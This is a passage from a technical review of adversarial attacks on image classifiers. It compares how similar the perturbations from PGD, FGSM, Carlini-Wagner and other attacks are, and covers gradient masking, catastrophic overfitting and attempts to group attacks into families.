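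Another approach is to assign each restart a different wrong class to target. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) does this and outperforms ordinary PGD with random restarts. Tashiro and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, this method lowered accuracy to 44.03%, compared with 44.51% for well-tuned PGD with the same number of steps.

The best class to target isn't always the network's second choice. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) shows two ImageNet photographs on which a PGD variant failed when it targeted the second choice but succeeded when it targeted the classes ranked 18th and 52nd. MALT picks targets by dividing the gap between two logits by the length of the difference between their gradients, which roughly estimates how much the image must change to reach the other class. On one of the strongest ImageNet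 networks, accuracy was 59.90% under a standard set of attacks and 59.84% under MALT, so the choice of target made the difference for very few additional images.

Recording which wrong label each restart produced would take almost no extra work. Two perpendicular perturbations that both change the label from "cat" to "dog" are more likely to share features than two that produce different labels. But the label is only a rough indication, since a network can have several features that favour "dog".

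### How many directions work

Right angles between successful runs would be surprising if only a few directions could fool the network. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, estimated how common such directions are with a measure called adversarial sparsity. For attacks with an L∞ budget, it works like this:

1. Set every pixel value's change to +ε or −ε by coin flip.
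2. Put the pixel values in random order.
3. Let PGD change the first m values in that order, and keep the others at their coin-flip settings.
4. Find the smallest m for which PGD fools the network, and average it over many random patterns.

A low average sparsity means that successful perturbations lie near almost any random pattern. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255, an undefended ResNet-18 had an average sparsity of 56.8. PGD had to choose only about 57 of the 3,072 pixel values, under 2%, and the rest could be set by coin flips. For adversarially trained networks, the average was between 202 and 277, or 7% to 9% of the values. These averages include only images on which the network is vulnerable.

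One algorithm can therefore easily produce successful perturbations that look unrelated. Two runs of the restricted attack with different random choices will give perturbations that share almost nothing except by chance. Their cosine will be within a few hundredths of 0, and their L1 distance will be close to 96.4, the score for unrelated perturbations.

The measure also gives a rough estimate of how many full-budget patterns succeed. If the successful ones were scattered evenly, the sparsity would be about d minus the base-2 logarithm of their number. A sparsity of 57 would then mean that one pattern in 2⁵⁷ works, or about one in 10¹⁷. Random noise would almost never hit one, even though more than 10⁹⁰⁰ would exist. Real adversarial patterns surely cluster, so these figures only indicate scale.

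For attacks with an L2 budget, Olivier and Raj measured the angle between a random direction and the nearest successful perturbation. The angle averaged 0.18 radians (about 10°) for the undefended network and 30° to 34° for the adversarially trained ones.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, restricted PGD more simply, by letting it change only a random subset of pixel values, chosen separately for each image. On an ordinary ImageNet network, the success rate dropped significantly only when the subset fell below about 10% of the pixel values.

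They also found that success under an L∞ budget depends almost entirely on the budget times the share of pixel values in the subset, so halving the number of values an attack may change has about the same effect as halving the budget. The linear model described earlier gives the same rule. Under an L2 budget, success depends on the budget times the square root of the share.

Suppose we randomly divide an image's pixel values into ten equal groups and run PGD on each group separately. At a generous budget, most of the ten attacks should work on a typical image. No two attacks change the same pixel value, so the cosine between any two perturbations is 0. If a linear model is roughly right, the successful attacks still all work the same way, by making many small changes that add up in one score. Godfrey and colleagues interpret their results as support for this explanation of adversarial examples.

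### FGSM and PGD on different networks

Most distance tables use FGSM and PGD as the standard for "closely related" attacks. As in the three-pixel example, their perturbations match where the loss is nearly linear, because the gradient keeps its signs there, and differ where the loss curves enough to change some of those signs.

Gradient entries near zero are likely to change sign first. They correspond to pixel values with little influence on the loss, so FGSM and PGD perturbations can differ in many signs and still produce nearly the same loss. In the training run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed, PGD's average loss was at most 1.05 times FGSM's until the network collapsed.

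Melamed and colleagues measured how close to linear real networks are at this scale by comparing the gradient between the clean image and the edge of the budget, using two networks from a ranking of the most robust ones. The gradient changed very little along random directions, but the small changes accumulated along the direction of the gradient, which matters more for FGSM. The relative change was about as large for ImageNet as for CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, although ImageNet images have almost 50 times as many pixel values. On networks like these, FGSM and PGD should agree reasonably well.

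*Measuring the False Sense of Security* reports the FGSM–PGD cosine for more than twenty CIFAR-10 networks to measure gradient masking, which occurs when a network's gradients point away from existing adversarial examples. A masked network seems robust because the attack has no useful gradient to follow. The table gives the results for eight of the networks at a budget of 16/255.

| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | FGSM–PGD cosine |
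|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18, 20 passes through the data | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.18 |
| Undefended ResNet-18, 100 passes | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.03 |
| Ordinary training with clipped weight gradients | 39.0% | 4.0% | 0.05 |
| Trained on FGSM images at 8/255 | 17.0% | 7.0% | 0.55 |
| The same, in a run that collapsed | 57.5% | 0.0% | 0.05 |
| Trained on FGSM images at 16/255 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 0.03 |
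| Trained on PGD images at 8/255 | 17.0% | 8.0% | 0.58 |
| Trained on PGD images at 16/255 | 27.0% | 23.0% | 0.68 |

The sixth row is the clearest case of masking. The network looks extremely robust when tested only with FGSM, but PGD fools it on every image. SPSA, which estimates slopes from the network's outputs without using its gradients, reduces its accuracy to 1.0%. In the paper's plots for masked networks, the loss along the gradient direction rises sharply right next to the clean image and then falls quickly, which is why a single step fails.

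The cosine is a good measure of gradient masking among defended networks. Those with a large gap between their accuracy under FGSM and under stronger attacks tend to have low cosines. But undefended networks also have low cosines, and they have no defence that could mask their gradients. A cosine of 0.03 shows that the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to where PGD ends up. To tell whether a defence masks its gradients, we also need its accuracy under stronger attacks and under attacks that don't use gradients. The paper adds that the same defence can score differently on another architecture, so each architecture needs a robust network as its reference.

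FGSM may fail and PGD succeed whether a defence masks gradients or gives partial protection. Olivier and Raj distinguish the two cases by counting adversarial directions. Strong attacks reduce the accuracy of three older defences, feature squeezing, JPEG compression and spatial smoothing, to 0%. Under an L∞ budget, feature squeezing barely changed the sparsity of the undefended network (60.1 against 56.8). JPEG compression raised it to 80.9 and spatial smoothing to 77.7, so these two probably do remove some adversarial perturbations. None of the three helped under an L2 budget.

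The last column of the table matters most for the distance test. If FGSM and PGD both used the full budget on every pixel value, their L1 distance at 16/255 would be about 62 on the network in the last row and about 187 on the one trained on FGSM images at the same budget. Even training an undefended network for longer lowered the cosine from 0.18 to 0.03. Researchers who use the distance between FGSM and PGD as their standard for a small distance will get a different standard from every network.

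### When the two attacks part during training

The collapsed run in the table shows catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of resistance to PGD that Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed when they trained on FGSM images. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still describes this as a central obstacle to low-compute adversarial training.

After a collapse, FGSM barely functions as an attack. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images classified 87.4% and 90.3% of clean images correctly, but 90.9% and 95.1% of FGSM images, so the perturbation made the images easier to classify. Researchers call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and the network learns to recover the label from the resulting pattern. On such a network, the distance between FGSM and PGD therefore compares a perturbation that helps the network classify the image with one that attacks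 it.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a one-layer network with four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, so even tiny random changes to the image altered the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the average cosine between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random nearby point from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse. They could not identify a responsible filter in deep networks.

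Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when those two gradients point in different directions. With it, FGSM training did not collapse even at budgets of 24/255 and 32/255, though training took about three times as long. This is better evidence than a correlation because they deliberately changed the curvature and the failure disappeared.

They also tested the older remedy of starting FGSM from a random point. This helps, apparently because it makes the perturbations smaller. Cutting the step of plain FGSM from 8/255 to 7/255 worked almost as well, giving 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for ordinary FGSM. *SORA* (2026) lists later variations on both ideas, including larger random noise and step sizes that adapt to each image.

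Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse in finer detail by saving a ResNet-18 every 100 training batches on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive copies, the cosine between the training attack's perturbations and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00, and accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. In more closely spaced measurements, the cosine began to fall 200 to 300 batches before the robustness did.

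Pan also kept a running average of the network's weights. Throughout the event, the averaged network's cosine stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, and its accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46%.

Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% to 77% of the robustness. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so nothing pushes them back. The measurements support this well for these networks. However, the general argument is informal, and resetting the weights to their average did not fix plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

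Two other papers focus more on what the collapsed network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM perturbation to the trigger of a backdoor, a planted pattern that a network associates with a particular label. This comparison fits the label leaking in Mądry and colleagues' networks. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely loses features that several classes share. Both accounts could be true alongside Pan's, since a drift in the weights can change which features the network uses.

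Even two versions of PGD can behave differently. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, measured accuracy rose to 86% under a three-step PGD with steps of 2/255, while the ten-step version defeated the network. A table that listed both as "PGD" would hide a larger difference than many papers report between a new attack and an old one.

### What repeated runs add to the comparison

The repeat score corrects for the choice of network because it comes from the same network as the rest of the table. A low cosine between a new attack and PGD is evidence of a different direction only if two PGD runs on that network have a much higher cosine with each other.

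The test probably works poorly on an undefended network. On the undefended ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255, FGSM and PGD perturbations have a cosine similarity of only 0.06, and those from different PGD restarts may well be orthogonal, so a new attack could hardly score lower.

Repeated PGD runs may be more alike on a PGD-trained network. At 8/255, *Measuring the False Sense of Security* reports a cosine of 0.72 between FGSM and PGD perturbations on the network trained with PGD at that budget. If two PGD runs each have that cosine with FGSM, and the remaining parts of their perturbations are unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.72², or about 0.52. This prediction needs to be checked, because the geometry allows a cosine as low as 0.04, and Mądry and colleagues report right angles between runs without separating ordinary from adversarially trained networks.

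Repeated runs of FGSM and PGD need random starts. FGSM is otherwise deterministic, and so is PGD when it starts from the clean image, so running either one twice would give a cosine of exactly 1 and make any other attack look new. It also makes sense to repeat PGD with different numbers of steps and step sizes, since a new attack will rarely match its settings. The new attack's cosines with PGD can then be compared, image by image, with the whole spread of PGD's cosines with its own variants.

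## Do different attack algorithms converge on the same perturbation?

PGD's random restarts show that the same attack on the same network can produce successful perturbations that point in unrelated directions, so low cosine similarity between perturbations from different attacks is unsurprising. Noise could still be hiding a shared pattern. If so, averaging many perturbations of the same image would reveal it.

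In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues compared perturbations from three attacks on 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes. The attacks were BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, all untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. For each photograph and attack, they computed three perturbations: one against a single network (ResNet-50), one averaged over 270 networks of many designs, and one averaged over 2,700 perturbations, made by attacking ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph on each of the 270 networks. They then computed the cosine similarity between perturbations from different attacks, using only the pixels inside the outline of the labelled object.

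| Perturbations compared | Mean cosine between two attacks |
|---|---|
| From ResNet-50 alone | 0.13 to 0.31 |
| Averaged over 270 networks | 0.40 to 0.58 |
| Averaged over 270 networks and ten noisy copies | 0.43 to 0.64 |

Each range covers the three possible pairs of attacks. Menn and colleagues did not clip the attacked images to the valid pixel range, so the agreement can't come from a limit that only lets black pixels get lighter and white pixels get darker.

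### The masking account and its tests

The averaged perturbations look like faint photographic negatives of the object, such as a shark or a tree frog. Adding a negative to the photograph lowers the contrast of the features that identify the object, which Menn and colleagues call the masking effect. These features are in the photograph itself, so any attack that only has to remove the correct label should find them. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) had already proposed that perturbations contain recognisable features hidden by heavy noise, and used averaging to reveal them.

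The account predicts less agreement when the attacker chooses which wrong label to target. Turning a hen into a cock mostly requires a bigger, redder crest, and one appears in the averages. But there are many ways to turn a car into a snake, so different networks produce different changes, which tend to cancel in the average.

To test whether the features are recognisable, Menn and colleagues inverted and rescaled the averaged BIM perturbations and asked people which of the 20 classes each one showed. They chose correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG-16, which the researchers had left out of the average, correctly classified 56% of the BIM averages and 38% of those from each of the other two attacks. It did no better than chance on perturbations from ResNet-50 alone. Subtle changes designed to confuse computer vision can also affect human perception, according to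 *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024).

Menn and colleagues tested whether the recognisable shapes affected the network or were only a by-product. They applied the averaged perturbations either only inside the object's outline or only outside it, changing every affected pixel value by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the clean photographs correctly. Changes inside the outline reduced this to between 32.2% and 37.0%, while changes to the background reduced it to between 60.6% and 69.0%, even though the background covered more of the image. Random changes of the same size had practically no effect.

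The perturbed pixels on the object clearly cause most of the attacks' effect. It is less clear that the recognisable shape is responsible, because the region inside the outline also contains everything else the attacks put there. The background also contributes, since accuracy falls to between 13% and 20% when the perturbation covers the whole image.

### A common part and a lasting difference

A simple model shows how much agreement the cosines imply. Suppose each perturbation is the sum of three parts: one common to all attacks on that image, one peculiar to the attack, and noise. Let C, S and N be their squared lengths. If the parts are at right angles to one another and have the same sizes in both attacks, averaging m perturbations with independent noise gives

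$$\cos = \frac{C}{C + S + N/m}.$$

As m grows, the noise term vanishes and the cosine approaches C/(C + S). A cosine of 0.5 then means the common part and the peculiar part have equal squared lengths. In the last row of the table, the peculiar part has between 0.56 and 1.33 times the squared length of the common part.

If two attacks' perturbations have a cosine of 0.25 on one network and 0.5 after averaging, then in this model a quarter of each original perturbation's squared length is shared by both attacks, a quarter is specific to that attack, and half is noise. So noise hides agreement, as Menn and colleagues argue. But if noise were the only difference between the attacks, enough averaging would bring the cosine close to 1. The data support both a shared component and a difference that averaging doesn't remove.

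This conclusion assumes that averaging removed nearly all the noise. If leftover noise explained the whole gap in the second row, and the noisy copies were independent, averaging ten times as many perturbations should have raised the cosines from 0.40 and 0.58 to 0.87 and 0.93, but they rose only to 0.43 and 0.64. However, the ten copies pass through the same network, so averaging them can't remove effects specific to that network.

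A better check would be to split the 270 networks in half and compare BIM's averages over the two halves. A cosine near 1 would confirm that the gap between BIM and the other attacks is real. If the two averages agreed no better than BIM and DeepFool do, leftover noise could explain the gap.

If the common part makes up different shares of the two perturbations, the cosine after averaging is the square root of the product of those shares, so a cosine of 0.5 could mean 80% in one attack and 31% in the other. The noise is also unlikely to be independent when two attacks use the same network, because both follow that network's gradients. Some of the agreement in the first row probably comes from ResNet-50 rather than the photograph, which would make the part common to all networks smaller than those cosines suggest.

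### Do the averages represent real attacks?

The perturbation averaged over 270 networks differs from the one computed to fool any single network. ResNet-50 classified 0.0% of the photographs correctly under its own BIM perturbations and 13.0% under the averaged ones. The figures were 7.0% and 18.5% for Carlini-Wagner, and 4.5% and 14.0% for DeepFool. The averaged perturbations were more effective on the other three test networks, where accuracy was 13.2% under the averaged BIM perturbations and 63.3% under ResNet-50's.

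The averaged perturbation is thus a strong attack that exploits what many networks have in common, while the perturbation made for ResNet-50 also exploits something particular to that network. Two attack algorithms could therefore converge on the same averaged perturbation and still fool ResNet-50 in different ways.

Measuring the cosine only inside the object's outline also favours agreement, because the masking account predicts agreement there. The outline covers about 45% of the average image, so if the perturbations were equally strong everywhere and unrelated in the background, a cosine of 0.5 inside the outline would become 0.23 over the whole image. The restriction is a fair test of the account because the outlines came from existing annotations, but these cosines are not comparable with whole-image ones.

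BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool all use gradients, so their perturbations may be similar because the attacks rely on the same information. Menn and colleagues therefore added two attacks that search at random. For the Square attack, they averaged about 27,000 perturbations for each of 40 photographs. The One-pixel attack, which they allowed to change three pixels, took about 80 hours of computing per averaged perturbation, so they used only ten photographs. The object's shape appeared in both sets of averages.

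The Square attack uses random search, so calculating gradients can't be what causes the shape. But the evidence is visual, and random search still depends on gradients indirectly. When the loss is roughly linear, a random change raises it only if the change has a positive inner product with the gradient. A search that keeps such changes drifts along the gradient, and averaging thousands of searches gives a rough estimate of it. The Square attack's results therefore extend the finding to another procedure, but they don't show that an attack with a different objective would find the same shape.

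### The same attack on different networks

Averaging gradients over networks does little unless the gradients have something in common. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) measured the cosines between the gradients of five ImageNet networks and found averages from 0.01 to 0.04. The paper correctly describes the gradients as almost orthogonal, but even a small common part can dominate an average over enough networks.

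Suppose the gradients of every pair of networks have a cosine of 0.02. The part they share then makes up 2% of the squared length of a single gradient, but about 85% of the squared length of an average over 270. This would explain how a clear picture of a shark can emerge from perturbations that look like noise. The average would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a typical network's gradient, so it would represent any one network poorly.

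The part of a gradient that averaging removes can still fool the network it came from. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) averaged the gradient of one network, ResNet-34, over 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph. They split the original gradient into a part along this average and a leftover part at a right angle to it. Small changes in either direction fooled ResNet-34. On another network, DenseNet-121, small changes along the average worked, but even large changes along the leftover part did not. This example uses only one photograph, but it matches the ResNet-50 results, where what looks like noise across 270 networks can be an effective attack on the network it came from.

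Across 5,000 photographs, Wu and colleagues also found that averaging over more noisy copies steadily raised the cosine similarity between the source model's gradient and another network's. Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021), in *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples*, compared finished perturbations from four source models and found the same general pattern. FGSM was an exception, and its results suggest that perturbations can become much better at fooling other networks without becoming much more alike. Averaging the gradient signs over noisy copies hardly changed the similarity of FGSM's perturbations, but raised their success rate from 24.4% to 42.0% when they were transferred from Inception-v3 to ResNet-101.

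*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) shows that the perturbations computed against two models correlated more strongly when the models' gradients were better aligned.

The choice of network appears to matter more than the choice of attack. Perturbations from two attacks on ResNet-50 had cosine similarities of 0.13 to 0.31, while gradients from two networks had cosine similarities of at most 0.04. The first figures were computed over the object only and the second over the whole image, but the gap is large. A table of distances between FGSM on one network and a new attack on another would therefore mostly measure the difference between the networks.

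### L2 and L∞ attacks

Some of the lasting difference between BIM and the other two attacks may come from how they measure perturbation size. BIM has an L∞ limit, while Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool minimise L2 distance. When the loss is linear, the best L∞ step follows the gradient's signs and the best L2 step follows the gradient itself, as in the three-pixel example. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) shows that the best step under an L1 limit changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient entry.

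For a CIFAR-10 image whose gradient entries follow a Gaussian distribution, the L∞ and L2 steps have a cosine similarity of about 0.80. The L1 step has a cosine similarity of about 0.07 with the L2 step and only 0.018 with the L∞ step, which is one standard deviation of the cosine similarity between two random sign patterns. Two attacks can therefore use the same gradient and still produce perturbations that look unrelated.

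*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) shows that L2 perturbations of ImageNet photographs follow the object's outline, while L∞ perturbations look like random noise across the whole image because the sign function turns even the tiniest gradient entry in the background into a full-size change. The paper adds that applying the sign function abandons the optimal direction, but this is true only under an L2 limit.

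This probably explains why the object appears in BIM's averages too. The signs vary from network to network in the background, where gradients are weak, so they cancel out. They agree more often on the object, so averaging recovers some of the information about gradient strength that the sign function discarded.

*Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) concludes that L1 and L∞ attacks find very different perturbations and exploit different regions of the input space. Its evidence is the share of one attack's perturbations that would fit within another attack's budget. For example, at most 7.4% of the L1 perturbations fit within the L2 budget. A defence guaranteed for one budget therefore gives little assurance against perturbations outside it. But this share measures the size and shape of the perturbations, not whether the attacks have a common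 mechanism. The L1 step in the CIFAR-10 example could exceed an L∞ budget even though it came from the same gradient as the L∞ step.

Garaev and colleagues measured how strongly a network's internal activity on attacked images correlated with its activity on the clean ones. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.686 for PGD with an L2 limit of 0.25 and 0.587 with an L∞ limit of 0.025. On a network trained to resist L2 attacks, the figures were 0.981 and 0.751. They conclude that L∞ attacks disturb the network more than L2 attacks.

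However, the attacks had very different budgets. An L∞ limit of 0.025 on a CIFAR-10 image allows an L2 size of up to 1.39, more than five times the L2 attack's limit, so size alone could explain the result. Comparing each attacked image with the clean one also can't show whether the two attacks disturb the same features. Testing that would require comparing the L2 and L∞ images with each other at matched L2 sizes.

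### Traces of the algorithm

If attacks produce consistently different perturbations, a classifier should be able to tell which attack made each one. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) found that a ResNet-50 could be trained to sort perturbations into 17 classes, covering five attacks and several budgets. Given the attacked images instead of the perturbations, the network was right 54.84% of the time, still far above the 6% expected from guessing. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) also distinguished attack algorithms on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

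Such a classifier may need very little information. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by exactly the budget, which is easy to recognise whatever the direction of the perturbation. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) traced the effects of attacks to parameters inside the network. They found that attacks differ in which parts of the network and the image they target. This is better evidence than a recognisable perturbation that the attacks differ in a way that matters to the network.

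The averaging experiment does not seem to have been directly replicated in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which compared three attacks on models that process both images and text. M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which have similar designs, activated almost the same internal features at every depth. SSA-CWA shared many features with them in an early layer but fewer in deeper layers. These results are consistent with perturbations that are partly common to all the attacks and partly specific to each, though the paper did not average over networks.

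### Sixteen attacks and the labels they produce

Attacks might also converge on the same wrong label. In *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning*, Jung, Akhtar and Hassan (2021) ran 16 gradient attacks against four ImageNet networks on 1,000 photographs. One photograph of jeans became "miniskirt" in 63 of the 64 attack-network combinations, but most photographs had no dominant label. The label often stayed the same across attacks on one network but often differed between networks under the same attack, so Jung and colleagues conclude that the network influences the label more than the attack does.

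Different attacks may produce the same wrong label because the network already ranked that label second on the clean image. The wrong label was the second-ranked one in 52.2% of all cases. An attack that only has to lower the score of the correct class will often end up in the runner-up class, whichever pixels it changes. Matching labels are therefore weak evidence of matching perturbations.

Agreement between attacks varied widely. On MobileNet, a small network, the L1 and L2 versions of BIM produced the same label for 973 of 1,000 photographs. At the other extreme, an L1 attack that follows the decision boundary matched L∞ FGSM for only 274 photographs on VGG-16. None of the 15 most similar pairs included an L∞ attack, while 12 of the 15 least similar pairs did.

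The budgets were again unequal, which may explain this result even if L∞ attacks don't work differently. On three of the networks, the L∞ limit of 8 allowed perturbations about 5.5 times as long in L2 as the L2 limit of 560 did. A longer perturbation can move an image past the nearest wrong class and into another.

Failed attacks also reduce the number of matches. On Inception-v3, L∞ FGSM fooled the network on only 663 photographs. L∞ PGD produced the same wrong label on 363 of those, or just about 55%.

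## Can distance measurements sort attacks into families?

Nobody can test a defence against every attack, so its builders have to choose which ones to use. If attacks fell into families whose members change images in similar ways, testers could run just one from each family. Puccetti and colleagues looked for such families by measuring distances.

They ran 12 attacks against two CIFAR-10 networks, ConvNet12 and ResNet50, on 100 images with 222 combinations of attack and settings. Seven of the attacks have already appeared here: FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, JSMA and HopSkipJump. The other five were:

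- Elastic Net, which adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective
- NewtonFool, which lowers the probability of the original class step by step
- ZOO, which uses the Carlini-Wagner objective but estimates slopes from the network's output scores
- Boundary, which starts from an image that already gets a wrong label and takes random steps towards the clean one
- UNI, presumably a universal perturbation

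The researchers computed 12 measures of how each attacked image differed from the clean image. Four were the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ distances. The other eight, taken from research on image quality, measure distortions such as blockiness or colour shifts.

They also recorded whether the classifier mislabelled the image and whether two detectors flagged it. One detector, MagNet, reconstructs each image with a network trained on clean images and flags those it reconstructs badly. The other, feature squeezing, flags an image if simplifying it changes the classifier's predictions too much. Attacks counted as a family only if they were similar in their measurements, success and detectability.

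### Clusters of similar measurements

Puccetti and colleagues grouped the images with k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a chosen number of clusters so that each item is close to its cluster's average. On ConvNet12, two of the 12 clusters together contained 68% of the BIM images, 64% of the PGD images and 29% of the FGSM images, but at most 5% of the images from any other attack. They concluded that FGSM, BIM and PGD belong together, as they had expected because the three attacks use similar procedures. Boundary and HopSkipJump also clustered together on both networks.

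We can compare any two attacks more closely by taking the smaller of their published shares in each cluster and adding these up. The total is 100% if both attacks are spread over the clusters in the same proportions, and 0% if they have no cluster in common.

| Pair of attacks | Overlap on ConvNet12 | Overlap on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary and HopSkipJump | 96% | 100% |
| BIM and PGD | 74% | 71% |
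| FGSM and BIM | 61% | 66% |
| FGSM and HopSkipJump | 59% | 59% |
| FGSM and PGD | 39% | 44% |
| ZOO and DeepFool | 73% | 23% |

FGSM overlaps less with PGD than with HopSkipJump, although HopSkipJump doesn't use the network's gradients. On ConvNet12, eight of the other attacks overlap with FGSM more than PGD does. The group of three is therefore weaker than it first appears.

ZOO and DeepFool look similar on ConvNet12 despite their different formulations, but most of their overlap disappears on ResNet50. If a shared formulation made attacks similar, ZOO should most resemble Carlini-Wagner, whose objective it uses. But ZOO's overlap with Carlini-Wagner on ConvNet12 is 66%, slightly less than its overlap with DeepFool. Carlini-Wagner required too much computation to run on ResNet50.

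### Predicting success and detection

Next, Puccetti and colleagues trained models to predict from the 12 measures whether an attacked image would fool the network. They trained each model on one attack's images and tested it on another's, reasoning that a model trained on one attack should also predict the success of similar attacks. The score was 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predictions and the outcomes, so 0 is perfect.

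On ConvNet12, models trained on either FGSM or BIM predicted the other attack's success with a score of 0.002, where lower is better. The model trained on FGSM did much worse on Boundary (0.131) and HopSkipJump (0.125). Puccetti and colleagues took this as support for grouping FGSM with BIM, but this time they left out PGD.

Most other pairs also scored close to 0, but this is weak evidence of similarity. Eight of the 12 attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time. If an attack always succeeds, a model that outputs the same positive number for every image gets a perfect score. PGD always succeeded, so Puccetti and colleagues disregarded its score on ConvNet12.

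FGSM succeeded only 70% of the time and BIM 88%, so the training data for their models included failed attacks. These models probably learned that small perturbations fail, and so wrongly predicted failure for Boundary's small but successful ones. If so, FGSM and BIM are grouped together because both had weak settings, not because they fool the network in the same way.

For the third analysis, Puccetti and colleagues trained models to predict whether a detector would flag an image. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance. In each cell of the table, the first number is for training on the first attack and testing on the second, and the second number is for the reverse.

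| Pair of attacks | ConvNet12 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary and HopSkipJump | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.23 / 0.41 |
| FGSM and BIM | 0.00 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.60 |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 0.17 / 0.06 | 0.62 / 0.47 |

On ConvNet12, Boundary and HopSkipJump are clearly the closest pair. Puccetti and colleagues describe them as the closest pair on ResNet50 too, but the scores there are higher for FGSM with BIM and for FGSM with DeepFool. Those two pairs show almost no relationship on ConvNet12, so a tester who used one network's results to choose attacks for the other would have chosen badly.

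The detection rates also differ widely among the three attacks that the clustering grouped together. The detectors flagged 4% to 6% of FGSM images, 63% to 65% of BIM images and 99% to 100% of PGD images. Testing these detectors only on PGD would make them look excellent, even though they miss nearly every FGSM image.

Puccetti and colleagues conclude that measuring perturbations is not a reliable way to choose representative attacks and that leaving out almost any attack could compromise the evaluation of a defence.

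### What the measurements leave out

All 12 measures compare an attacked image with its clean original, so they describe the size and texture of a perturbation but not its direction relative to another attack's. If we reverse the sign of every change in an FGSM perturbation, it should lower the loss instead of raising it, at least where the loss is close to linear. But the attacked image's L0, L1, L2 and L∞ distances from the clean image stay the same, unless some pixel values reach the end of their range.

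Several of the measures also repeat one another. Mean squared error, for example, is the squared L2 distance divided by a constant. ERGAS and RASE both divide the typical error by the image's brightness, and ERGAS is 6.9 to 7.0 times RASE in all six sample rows that Puccetti and colleagues published. The clustering therefore counts perturbation size several times.

Perturbation size also varied widely because of the settings. PGD's budget ranged from 0.01 to 10, but pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget above 1 sets no limit. The listed range for FGSM was only 0.001 to 0.01, though the list must contain an error, since one sample FGSM image has a largest change of 0.03. These budgets could explain both FGSM's low overlap with PGD and its low detection rate. The same attacks might have formed a much tighter group at equal budgets.

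A tester has no good reason to drop an attack based on these 12 measures. The broader warning against almost any reduction in the set of attacks doesn't follow, because Puccetti and colleagues did not test groupings based on direction, procedure or transfer. Boundary and HopSkipJump remain the best-supported pair. They use similar procedures, but both also end with small perturbations, which could explain why they cluster together even if their perturbations point in different directions.

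Clustering the attacks by direction would require the cosine for each of the 66 pairs, measured at equal budgets, along with repeat scores and the scores of unrelated perturbations.

### Networks that name the attack

A network given the whole perturbation can often distinguish between attack methods, although the 12 numbers that Puccetti and colleagues used were not enough to do so reliably. Their further conclusion that different methods do not leave distinguishable perturbations is therefore too strong.

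Souri and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD, DeepFool, two versions of Carlini-Wagner and an adversarial patch, which changes only one small square of the image. They used four source models and several settings. They then trained a ResNet18 to identify which attack, if any, had been used on each image. It was 57.55% accurate when given only the image and 94.23% accurate when also given the perturbation.

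| Correct answer | Accuracy from the image alone | Accuracy from image and perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.0% | 100% |
| PGD | 73.5% | 99.9% |
| DeepFool | 56.2% | 99.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 73.4% | 98.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 33.4% | 71.6% |
| Patch | 58.4% | 99.9% |

Some of this improvement is trivial. A clean image is easy to identify because its perturbation is zero, and a patch is easy to identify because it is a square of changes surrounded by zeros. DeepFool and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner should be harder to tell apart, since both search for small L2 changes, but the network recognised both almost perfectly.

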